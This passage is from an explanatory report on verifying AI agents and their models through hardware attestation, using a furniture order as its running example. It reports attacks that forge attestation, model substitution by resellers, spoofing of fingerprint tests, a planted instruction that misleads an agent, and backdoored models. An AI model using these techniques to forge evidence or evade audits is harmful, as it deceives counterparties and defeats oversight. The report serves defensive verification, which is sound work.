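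This reply would satisfy the owner of an honest server, who can install the update and keep it, but it gives a verifier much less assurance. A dishonest host can go back to old firmware, because Milan cannot prevent rollback of the part in question. Shen and Qin agree that the 2021 fix was effective by itself, since the old firmware gave access only to old keys. But the fix relied on a separation between firmware versions, and the theft of the root seed defeats it. AMD is right that the chain begins with a known flaw, but a verifier still cannot distinguish a forged Milan report from a real one.

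Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Later EPYC generations, built on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs, have an extra check that stops the first stage. Shen and Qin did not show whether those generations have the weakness behind the second stage, and their conclusion covers "at least" the first generation. AMD's bulletin also lists the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors and embedded versions of Milan. The workstation chips have the first-stage flaw but lack the version-based attestation keys.

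Newer AMD processors have had a different problem, a genuine signature on a false measurement. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes an attack called Mior, in which ETH Zurich researchers who controlled the hypervisor and BIOS of a Zen 5 server made a malicious virtual machine's reports describe a harmless one. They also turned on debugging in a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it, then read and changed its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers consider Zen 3 (the design behind Milan) and Zen 4 potentially affected but have not tested them.

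AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers another part of the fix in December. Customers have to get the update from their server's maker. Skyfall, disclosed the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, let a host recover a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, but it doesn't forge attestation reports.

Mior is one of several related results from 2026. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack that breaks SEV-SNP from the host's software and forges attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack succeeded every time and required no code inside the victim's virtual machine. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), published on the ETH Zurich researchers' site for this work, describes how a malicious hypervisor could read and write inside a "fully attested" virtual machine. XCA also describes BreakFAST,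 which forges attestation too. Mior was a separate flaw from Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked did not stop it. A verifier that updated its policy after one of these disclosures had to update it again after the next.

### Earlier failures in TPMs and phones

TPMs have failed too. In 2017 researchers found ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's chips that made it feasible to work out some private keys from the public ones. Owners had to update the firmware and replace the weak keys. Shen and Qin recount that in 2023 another group used physical fault attacks to compromise the firmware TPMs in AMD's consumer processors.

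The newest flaws come from sample code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for TPM makers. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, first published in August 2026, covers two of them. One could let an attacker with high privileges on the machine obtain a certificate for a false attestation key and use that key to sign false TPM reports. The other leaks information through timing and could also lead to false attestation keys. AMD believes both affect its firmware TPMs and started sending fixes to computer makers in May. Its list of affected processors includes many desktop and laptop models but, among ordinary server chips, only the EPYC 4004 and 4005 series. A certificate issued to a false key before the update would still look valid afterwards, so its issuer would also have to revoke it.

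The purchasing manager may approve orders on a phone, so the phone's attestation key matters too. Android's original scheme put the same attestation key on a large batch of phones, partly so that websites could not use the key to track a single phone. Anyone who extracted the key from one phone could use it to attest to software on other devices, and revoking the key affected every phone in the batch. Google has since moved newer phones to keys that each device generates, with short-lived certificates issued over the internet. A leaked key is now useful for less time, and revoking it affects fewer people.

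### The vendors' position on physical attacks

Intel responded to TEE.fail by restating that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also declined to fix a physical attack reported by a group including KU Leuven researchers.

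AMD has released fixes for at least one attack that it calls outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor of EPYC chips from the 7003 to the 9005 series. AMD began releasing the fixes in November 2025. A verifier can therefore use the scope statement to see what AMD has promised to defend against, though AMD sometimes fixes other flaws too.

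How reasonable the position is depends on who has the server. If the purchasing company rents a machine in a well-run data centre, its staff cannot attach anything to the memory. The supplier has to trust the cloud provider to guard the building, which requires less trust than giving it access to everything in the agent's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as risks that remain. Vendors also promote confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, and a customer who takes that literally will expect more protection than the scope statement covers.

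The position fails when the operator under examination owns the machine. Chuang and colleagues found this situation in several blockchain systems that accept any participant who can present a valid quote. In BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, they showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early. Secret, a private-contract network with a market value of about $57 million, shared one master key among all its participating machines, and the researchers obtained the key by attacking one machine. An AI agent on a server in its operator's own office has the same problem, because the supplier wants protection from the purchasing company, which can open the server's case.

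Putting physical attacks out of scope also doesn't exclude the Milan extraction, Mior or Fabricked, since they work through software. The ETH Zurich team points out that AMD explicitly distrusts the host's firmware, so AMD's own threat model covers an attacker who modifies it.

### Minimum versions and revocation

The verifier's simplest defence is to reject reports from old firmware. This has worked against some flaws. One, made public in 2025, let an attacker with administrator access load malicious processor microcode. AMD issued updates and made the repair visible in the attestation report, so a confidential virtual machine could check that its host had installed it. The same approach can work against Mior once the fixes reach server owners, because the attack falsifies the measurement but does not extract AMD's signing key from the chip.

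A strict minimum version excludes honest servers while they wait for their manufacturer's update. With Mior, that wait lasted at least from August to December. Version numbers also may not change after a repair. In its notice on the security-processor attack, AMD says that the boot loader's version number did not change in the Milan package. A verifier that checked only that number could not tell repaired Milan machines from unrepaired ones. The notice lists a separate platform-information bit beside each fix.

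Requiring a minimum version gives no protection against a forger who has a stolen Milan root seed, because the forger can claim whatever version the verifier demands. It doesn't stop TEE.fail either, because that attack extracted its key from a machine that was already up to date.

Chip makers revoke compromised keys by publishing a list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. A verifier checks a recent copy of the list before it trusts a signature. This takes little effort, but it only works for keys that somebody knows are compromised. An owner who extracts the key from his own server has no reason to disclose it, and reports forged with that key look like the server's real ones.

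Revocation can also burden an honest owner. On Milan, a firmware update derives the new key from the same root seed, so a thief who has the seed can compute the new key too. The only safe course is to reject that chip permanently. On an Intel server, a security update can lead to a new certification key, but it doesn't change the memory encryption, so someone with physical access could repeat the extraction.

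### Excluding hardware and listing known machines

A verifier can refuse a whole generation of processors. This is a sound response for Milan, and it works even against forged reports because AMD certifies each processor family under a separate intermediate key. Someone with a Milan seed can lie about the firmware version but cannot make the certificate chain show a newer family. Customers whose cloud still runs their agents on Milan servers have to move or lose access to the supplier.

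Applied to physical attacks, the same rule would leave the supplier with almost nothing to accept:

| Processor generation | With physical access | Through the host's software |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon, third generation | WireTap and Battering RAM break SGX | None of the attacks described here |
| Intel Xeon, fourth and fifth generation, and Xeon 6 | TEE.fail extracts the attestation key; DDRop forges TDX measurements | None of the attacks described here |
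| AMD EPYC 7003 (Milan, Zen 3) | Battering RAM falsifies attestation | Root seed extracted; Mior thought possible but untested |
| AMD EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines | Mior thought possible but untested |
| AMD EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | TEE.fail takes keys from inside a virtual machine; DDRop can interfere with it | Mior forges measurements |

The last column is blank for Intel, but it covers only these attacks, so the blank is not evidence that TDX is safe from a dishonest host.

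A narrower rule is to accept only particular machines. Chuang and colleagues recommend listing individual processors known to be in physically secure places. AMD's report can include a chip number, and a TDX quote contains an identifier unique to the processor. A key taken from a second-hand server elsewhere is then useless, because that server is not on the list. The list may also help reveal a theft, if the same chip appears to be running far more agents than one server could hold.

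Keeping such a list takes work because cloud providers replace servers and move customers between them, and some prefer to hide AMD's chip number. Someone also has to confirm where each chip is. The entries should come from the cloud provider or an independent inspector, because if the purchasing company draws up the list, the supplier is relying on that company's word again. GPUs need their own entries, or a listed processor could be paired with an unlisted GPU. The list gives no protection if the attacker controls a listed machine. A dishonest host could extract the seed from a listed Milan server without moving it, and a key stolen before the server reached the data centre would remain valid after installation.

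### Proof that the machine is in a data centre

Most suppliers can't inspect a cloud provider's servers. They would prefer evidence that the agent's machine belongs to a named provider, but ordinary attestation doesn't include it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) traces the relay problem in attested connections to the same omission, because the evidence covers the software's integrity but not the server's location.

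*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signature to the processor's. The processor signs a quote of the confidential virtual machine. A TPM on the same server, or a virtual TPM linked to it, signs another quote that also covers the virtual machine's start-up. The key for this second signature traces back to the cloud provider's certificate. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the measurements that appear in both quotes. If the signatures are valid and the measurements match, the chip maker has vouched for the confidential virtual machine and the cloud provider has vouched for the server it runs on.

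Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and report practical overheads. They also proved in a formal model that the design resists malicious host software, including attempts to combine evidence from different machines. When the customer rents a whole physical server and runs its own hypervisor, the TPM evidence covers that hypervisor too.

The design does not yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, whose reports lack the runtime registers it needs for the comparison. Arm's equivalent technology has suitable registers, but no ordinary commercial hardware offered it when the paper appeared. Matching the two sets of measurements sometimes requires extra software inside the virtual machine, which somebody has to maintain and the verifier has to approve. The second signature also depends on TPMs, which have had their own cases of false attestation keys. If that signature can't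 be trusted, the supplier is left with ordinary attestation.

Most of all, the supplier must trust the provider's physical security. Rezabek and colleagues argue that this trust is reasonable because a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. Their argument is convincing when the provider is a large cloud company and the order is for 40 chairs. It is less convincing when the attacker might be a single technician, who has much less to lose than the company, or a government that can order the company to cooperate. The supplier can also take little comfort from it if the provider is a party to the dispute, for example because it sells the agent.

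Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain systems began adopting location checks and processor lists after TEE.fail. The furniture supplier could reasonably refuse Milan processors, require current firmware on all others, and accept attestation quotes only from machines that a known cloud provider vouches for. The 4,800-euro order is worth more than the equipment for any of these physical attacks, and an attacker can use a stolen key for many orders. If the company that placed the order owns the server and its location is unknown, the supplier should therefore trust the server's quote little more than the company's own statement about what it runs.

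## Establishing which model is running

If the supplier accepts the quote from the purchasing company's server, it knows which program placed the order, but in most cases the model isn't part of that program. The agent sends its questions over the internet to a model provider, along with the name of the model it wants, and the answer also includes a model name. Both names are only text, so any service along the way can pass the question to a cheaper model and fill in the expected name. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users today cannot check which model answered them, and warns that the quality of an answer is an unreliable guide to which model wrote it.

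### How often the name is wrong

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). An endpoint is the address at which a service offers a model, and weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training. The researchers ran the same prompts on each endpoint and on the released weights, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

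A difference doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. The provider may have quantised the weights (stored them at lower precision) to save money, or added a watermark. The test also misses some changes. With about ten samples per prompt, its median detection rate across a range of distortions was 77.4%, so a few of the other 20 endpoints may have differed too.

In a March 2026 audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a less regulated part of the market, "shadow" resellers. These sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the official service is unavailable, and don't document where they send the requests. The researchers found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. They then tested eight models from each of three popular resellers against the official services.

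Their main tool sends prepared questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one being sold, and another three (12.5%) matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The team also tested the tool on honest and swapped endpoints that it had set up itself. The tool wrongly flagged 3% of the honest endpoints and missed 5% of the swapped ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. The result covers only three of the 17 resellers, though, and a match with another model does not show that the reseller intended to deceive.

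The benchmark scores are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of MedQA's medical licensing questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of three resellers. Yet the fingerprint at all three resellers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fingerprint distance was normal at two of them, and nobody outside the resellers knows why the scores were lower.

A swap can also leave a benchmark score almost unchanged. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scores within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a test of graduate-level science. Their scores differ widely only on harder mathematics, where they are 3.33% and 14.44%. A company whose agent buys furniture would be unlikely to notice the swap, so it could in good faith misinform the supplier about which model chose the chairs.

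### Putting the model into the quote

If the purchasing company runs the model itself in a confidential virtual machine, the quote can cover the weights, even though the server reads them from disk after launch. Tinfoil (2026), which serves open models on protected hardware, does this by including a disk hash in the measured start-up settings. The same method can cover other files that an agent loads after launch.

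Its software first packs the weights and their configuration files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128 and repeats the process until a single root hash remains. Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, requires roughly 135 million blocks and four levels of hashing. The stored hashes add about 0.8% (32/4,096) to the size of the image.

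The root hash goes into the kernel's start-up settings, which the launch digest covers. Whenever the server reads a block, the kernel hashes it, follows the tree up to the root and returns an error if the result differs from the root hash. If a dishonest host changes a single weight on the disk, the model will not load. A signature on the model file would protect less, because the host could alter the disk after the server checks the signature.

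Tinfoil measured about 80% longer loading times when none of the data was already in memory. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the kernel no longer checks them and the model runs at full speed. From then on, the supplier relies on the GPU's own protection.

An agent's choices depend on more than the model's weights. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model, can change its behaviour without changing the main weights file, so it needs its own hash. The machine's measurements cover the system prompt and the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks words and how long its output can be, if these are in a measured file. If they arrive with each request, the machine has to measure the request too. The machine can hash the code of a tool that runs on it, but for a tool on someone else's server it can hash only the description and address. Evidence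 about the remote tool's code has to come from that server.

The company could combine all of these into one number:

identity = H(weights hash, adapter hash, prompt hash, settings hash, tool hashes)

Like the value in a TPM register, this number can't show which part has changed. Separate hashes are more useful because the supplier can then require an exact match for the weights and allow the prompt to vary.

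### Omega's layered attestation

Measuring everything again for each agent is slow. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's chips allow only about 500 on one server. This is a serious obstacle when agents call other agents that exist for only one task. The paper's system, Omega, puts many agents into a single confidential virtual machine, each in its own sandbox, and starts a new agent in about a tenth of a second.

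Omega saves time on attestation in a similar way, by measuring the parts that rarely change once and adding only what is new. Its authors call this differential attestation. It has three phases:

1. Platform initialisation. The AMD chip measures a small program called the trusted monitor. The monitor measures the firmware, which loads and measures the software that manages the agents. Start-up continues only if the measurements match reference values stored in the monitor. The platform also checks the GPU's attestation report and opens an encrypted channel to the card.
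2. Platform attestation. The user sends a nonce. Omega creates a temporary key pair and obtains a report from the AMD chip whose data field covers the nonce, the GPU's report and the new public key. After checking all this, the user agrees on a shared encryption key with Omega. Each user does this once.
3. Agent execution. The user sends a task, a policy and another nonce. On an application's first run, Omega fetches the agent's code, model, adapters and built-in policy, hashes them and keeps the hashes. When the agent has finished, Omega hashes the input, the user's policy and the result.

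The final report then has this form:

report = stored hashes (code, model, adapters, agent policy) + new hashes (input, user policy, result) + nonce

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. The first report therefore takes nearly 26 seconds. A later report can take about 0.2 seconds if Omega reuses the earlier measurements.

The policy in the report limits which tools the agent may call, with what arguments and how often. Omega enforces it outside the agent's sandbox. In one of the paper's examples, planted text says that guitars must be bought in pairs, and a limit of one purchase call blocks the second guitar. That limit would not stop a single order for 40 chairs instead of four, so the furniture company's policy would also have to limit the quantity.

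Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with an automated prover and showed that if a report passes verification, a genuine Omega system produced the result from the declared components. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works, so a forged quote would undermine every layer above the hardware. The design does not cover physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from timing and similar side effects, or attacks that only stop the service. It also assumes that a component with a matching hash behaves as expected. The prototype ran without the hardware barriers between agents and platform and without the measured start-up, so it was less protected than the design. The team estimated that the barriers would add at most 0.03% to task time.

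Running the model under protection added little overhead in these tests. With Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, throughput fell by less than 3% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. The first token, or piece of a word, arrived after 31 milliseconds instead of 23. Each agent turn took on average 7% longer than in an ordinary virtual machine and 36% longer than in a plain container without a virtual machine. Computing on encrypted data would avoid trusting the hardware with the prompt, but *OpenPcc* (2026) cites one such system that produces only about 0.2 tokens a second.

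### Open weights, closed weights and no attestation

How much the supplier learns from a matching hash depends on who can inspect the weights. If the model is open, anyone can download the published version, compute the root hash and compare it with the one in the quote. A match gives the supplier, or an auditor it trusts, the best available evidence about a model because it identifies the exact weights that were on the server.

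If the weights are closed, the provider can publish their hash and include it in the quote. Customers can then verify that the model hasn't changed, but they cannot tell from the hash whether it is as large or as capable as the provider claims. If an independent tester examines the model and publishes the results with its hash, those results apply to every server that shows the same hash and runs the model with the same settings.

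Owners of closed weights also need to keep the weights off machines they haven't approved. Tinfoil supports encrypted weights whose key goes only to an attested machine. The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard proposed by the company OPAQUE, also ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

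Most commercial agents use a hosted model without attestation. The supplier can then verify, at best, that the agent's program contacts the provider's official address and requests a certain model. This check is still useful because it rules out a shadow reseller. Web Proofs can add evidence that an answer came from the provider's server, but the supplier still has to trust the provider about which model ran behind that server.

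### What providers let customers check in late 2026

Most of the large providers' work on attestation is meant to protect privacy. It lets a customer confirm that the code handling a prompt won't leak it, but the customer can tell which model ran only if the measurements also cover the weights.

Cohere, a Canadian model developer, offers unusually detailed checks. Its documentation describes a program that customers run themselves to verify evidence from the processor and the GPU before sending any data. The program compares the measurements with signed, published policies and refuses the connection if they differ. Each response also comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check. The measurements cover the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy. The documentation doesn't list the weights separately, so a customer who needs to know which model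 is running would need to ask whether the measured workload determines the weights. The documentation describes the code as open source, but in September Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that Cohere planned to release the full serving software.

Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centres in 2026, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device will trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple will publish all the binaries for inspection. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware. It requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so a forger could not succeed with one vendor's stolen key. Apple was still phasing in these protections over the summer. The checks protect the device's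 owner, but Apple describes no proof that the owner could pass on to a third party such as a furniture supplier.

Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, gives outsiders less to check. For its first release, in November 2025, Google relied on an external auditor's review of the design and left deeper independent verification for later. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed the system, judged that it robustly limits the exposure of user data unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. Any promise about which Gemini model is running likewise depends on Google.

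*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November. The service processes prompts in attested environments. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), covers who may keep and read customers' data and includes no proof of which model ran. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a design for attested inference, but customers cannot buy this as a service. Most customers of both companies therefore still have only the model's name as evidence of which model is running.

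Several smaller providers, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, sell attestation as a main feature. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how an auditor can compare these providers' certificates with published fingerprints of the open-source code. Public logs keep old certificates, so an auditor can also check what ran on a particular day. This matters to the supplier if the purchasing company disowns its order months later.

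### Identifying a model from its answers

Customers without attestation can test the model's behaviour. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at being random. Asked to name a random number between 1 and 100, each model has its own favourites. The tester asks ten such questions in four languages, many times over, and compares the answers with those from a copy of the model that the tester trusts:

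score = average over all questions of JSD(trusted answers, endpoint's answers)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they share no answers. If the trusted copy answers "heads" to a coin-flip question 90% of the time and the endpoint does so 50% of the time, the JSD for that question is about 0.15. The tester rejects the endpoint when the average JSD across questions exceeds a chosen limit.

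Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for less than $35. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test's threshold could be set so that it rejected 7.3% of honest endpoints and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 queries, both error rates rose to 10.6%. One endpoint sold as a company's own flagship model was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two providers of the same model differed more than different models typically do.

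The test uses few enough resources to run often, but its error rate is too high for it to settle a dispute by itself. It also doesn't work on models that always reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o-series and some flagship chat models, because their one-word reply is no longer a direct sample.

A dishonest provider can also prepare for such tests. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can cheaply tune a weak model to pass several representative fingerprint tests as a stronger one, while keeping it useful for ordinary work. The paper also proves, in a simplified setting, that such tuning cannot make a weak model imitate a strong one on every possible question. The weak model doesn't need to, because auditors pay for each query, tend to ask a narrow range of questions and often judge the answers with a small classifier.

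Bruckner argues that a provider able to reproduce a model's answers to arbitrary simple questions would in effect be running that model. The spoofing result casts doubt on this, because the provider only has to imitate the model on the kind of question the auditor asks, and short everyday questions cover a narrow range. However, Zhang, Li and Wang studied other fingerprints, so Bruckner's method may be harder to fool.

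Even a perfect fingerprint would be of limited use to the furniture supplier. A fingerprint is based on an endpoint's answers to many test questions, and the provider could use the real model for those and a cheaper one for the order. The supplier also usually can't send test questions to the purchasing company's model. Fingerprinting is more useful to the purchasing company, which wants to know whether its provider is cheating.

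*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a method that makes it harder for a provider to treat test questions differently. With each answer, the provider publishes a hash that fixes a record of the model's internal activity. The verifier then chooses which parts of the record to inspect. The method detected all 17 simulated attempts to cheat on models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than current leading models. It added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the server handled 32 requests together.

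The provider can still answer with one model and produce the record with another. Doing so costs about as much as honest service, so cheating is no longer profitable. That would not deter an operator with a different motive, such as one that runs a tampered model to favour a certain supplier.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof can link one answer to one set of weights without revealing the weights or trusting a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights in the way a hash does. With the answer it sends a proof, which the verifier accepts under this condition:

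some weights W match the commitment, and the declared model design, run with W on this prompt, gives this answer

The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to make the proof. Earlier systems took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and Liu estimates that such proofs take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype with an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second on one H100. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of the work as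 "intermediate progress".

If running the model for the chair order costs two cents, a proof at that overhead would cost between 1.40 and 1.90 euros. That is affordable for an order of 4,800 euros, but not for every routine query an agent sends.

When the weights are private, a customer with a valid proof still cannot infer from a model's declared size that a large model did the work. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider can declare a large model and commit to weights that make most of it contribute almost nothing to the output. The provider can then produce each answer with only as much computation as a much smaller model needs. The proofs are still valid because the answers do follow from the committed weights.

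With public weights, anyone can check that the commitment belongs to the real model, so the attack doesn't apply. With closed weights, the customer learns only that the model has stayed the same, much as with a published hash. In the scheme Gong and colleagues describe, the verifier also needs the full prompt, so the purchasing company would have to show the supplier everything the agent had read, possibly including rival offers.

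| Method | What a pass shows | Where it fails | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hash in a hardware quote | A protected machine could load only these weights | Forged quotes; closed weights that nobody has inspected | Less than 3% of throughput; slower loading |
| Output fingerprint | The endpoint behaved like the named model during the test | Tuned imitations; a different model outside the test | About 120 one-word queries |
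| Committed record of internal activity | Cheating would have saved the provider almost nothing | Operators with other motives; untested on large models | At most 2.1% in batches of 32 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This answer follows from the committed weights | Closed weights that do little work | 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model |

For an open model, the supplier could reasonably accept a weight hash in an attestation quote from a data centre it trusts, and ask for a zero-knowledge proof only when it has no reason to trust the hardware.

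### Training and behaviour

A matching hash identifies the weights but doesn't show how they were made. If the developer trained the model on stolen data, or planted a hidden rule that favours one furniture brand, every genuine copy has the same flaw and the same hash. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as their defence against backdoored models, but it can only detect a backdoored model substituted for the approved one, not a backdoor already in the approved model.

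A separate technique is to prove how a model was trained. Liu cites a system that proves a released model came from a declared training process. Each training step takes 16.8 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps in sequence would take nearly two days. Even with such a proof, someone still has to decide whether the declared process produces a model fit to spend the company's money.

Knowing the hash isn't enough to predict what the model will do either. Most services pick words partly at random, so a model with the same weights and prompt may choose different chairs on different runs. Safety tests cover a limited set of situations, and an agent that reads web pages will encounter situations the tests didn't cover, including planted instructions.

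## Tying one action to the software that produced it

Suppose the supplier has accepted the quote from the purchasing company's server, so it knows that the approved agent is running there with the approved model. An order for 40 chairs then arrives from the company. The quote describes only the server, so the supplier still needs evidence that the agent wrote this order. An employee could have typed it into another program, or the company could have changed the agent's order from four chairs to 40.

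A connection that ends inside the protected machine helps tie an order to the software running there, as long as the agent itself sends the order over it. But both ends of a TLS connection hold the same secret keys, so either could have forged a record of what the other sent. If the company disowns the order three months later, the supplier's record of the connection would not convince an arbitrator.

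### Putting the order into the quote

The remedy is to have the hardware sign a fingerprint of the order. When the agent has finished, its program computes a hash and requests a quote with that hash in the data field:

data field = SHA-256(request, order, nonce)

The request is the text the agent started from, the order is the exact message it is sending, and the nonce is a number the supplier has just issued for this purchase. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, calls this a standard pattern and notes that reports from Intel's SGX have a field for it. The supplier computes the hash from its own copy of the three items and compares it with the one in the quote.

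Both sides have to write the data exactly the same way. If one puts the price before the quantity and the other puts it after, they get different hashes for the same order. The format must also mark where each item ends, because otherwise "4" followed by "0 chairs" is the same string as "40" followed by " chairs".

| What someone does | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Changes 40 chairs to 41 after the agent has finished | The hash of the order no longer matches the data field |
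| Changes the data field as well | The hardware's signature fails |
| Signs a new report with a home-made key | No certificate chain leads to a chip maker |
| Sends last week's order again | The nonce is old |
| Runs an altered purchasing program | The measurements differ from the reference values |
| Shows the supplier a different request from the one the agent received | The hash of the request no longer matches |
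| Gives the agent a false request from the start | Nothing |
| Writes an order in another program on the server and gets a quote for it | Nothing, unless only the approved program can request quotes |

The supplier must also mark each nonce as used once it accepts an order with that nonce. Otherwise it could accept the same order and quote twice if the company sent them again within a minute.

The table's last row matters most because the chip signs whatever bytes it receives. The hash is therefore evidence of authorship only if the approved program hashes nothing but its own orders and no other software can request a quote. Someone has to read the program's code to establish this. This is even harder to establish on a machine with only a TPM, because any software with enough privileges can usually have the TPM sign a hash of its choosing. The quote then shows that the machine was in a known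 state when some software submitted the order, but not which software it was.

### An experiment on an emulated TPM

Sokolov tried the binding on a TPM, using a signed record that lists what an agent did, who authorised the action and its outcome. A simulated start-up filled four of the TPM's registers, one of which represented the model. The quote's data field combined the hash of the action's outcome with a fresh nonce.

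When everything was in order, the verifier returned "Attested". When Sokolov put a different value in the model's register, the verifier returned "Contested" because the register didn't match, although the signature was still valid. It returned "Expired" for an old quote presented against a new nonce. It also rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine quote, because the hash had changed.

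These results are meant to accompany a separate judgement about whether the action was authorised. An order can be both authorised and contested, for example when the record shows the manager's approval but the quote shows an unapproved model. Someone reading only the company's records would see nothing wrong.

The TPM in the experiment was an emulator, an ordinary program on a developer's workstation. Whoever controls such a workstation can read the emulator's signing key and give its registers any value, so a forger could produce an "Attested" result. A real TPM is designed to prevent this. The verifier was also a simplified stand-in that didn't check certificates back to a TPM maker, a check that would normally expose an emulator. The model's register held a made-up label instead of the hash of a model file, and the data field left out the agent's input. Sokolov presents the work as a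 feasibility test. It shows that existing tools can carry out the protocol, but not how the protocol would hold up against a dishonest owner of real hardware.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

A company may not want to reveal its agent, since prompts and tool set-ups are often trade secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps the agent private while proving that a public guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content, processed a response.

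An open-source wrapper contains the guardrail and handles the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The protected environment measures the wrapper at start-up. The developer then loads the private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure. For each response, the wrapper obtains a signed document whose data field is a hash of the input and response. A user can compare the measurement with the public code and recompute the hash.

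The team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, using GPT-5.1 as its model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the protected environment. The check detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 trials, a changed byte in the signed document in all 100, and a changed response in all 100. These trials tested whether the software works as designed and did not include attacks on the hardware.

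The guardrail and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave. In one set of tests, the average response took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave keeps a whole Linux system in memory and needs a larger machine. That is roughly 138 dollars a month instead of 7.50, a small expense for a company placing 4,800-euro orders.

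The guardrails themselves made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3, a content filter, caught 54% of the unsafe material, and only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Loki, a fact checker, caught 81% of the false statements, and 71% of its alarms were correct. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and find ways past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety.

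The proof also has narrower gaps. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the enclave could prove that the wrapper called the service but not that the service ran the right filter. An unmeasured agent that can execute commands inside the enclave might get around the wrapper, so the team suggests letting developers load only prompts. In the version for chat users, the data field omits the input, so a developer could present a genuine answer to one question as the answer to another. Users also have to trust Amazon, because its hypervisor takes the measurements.

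A wrapper that refuses any order above 5,000 euros would be more useful to the furniture supplier than a content filter. A program can compare two numbers without error, and the supplier could check the rule by reading a few lines of public code.

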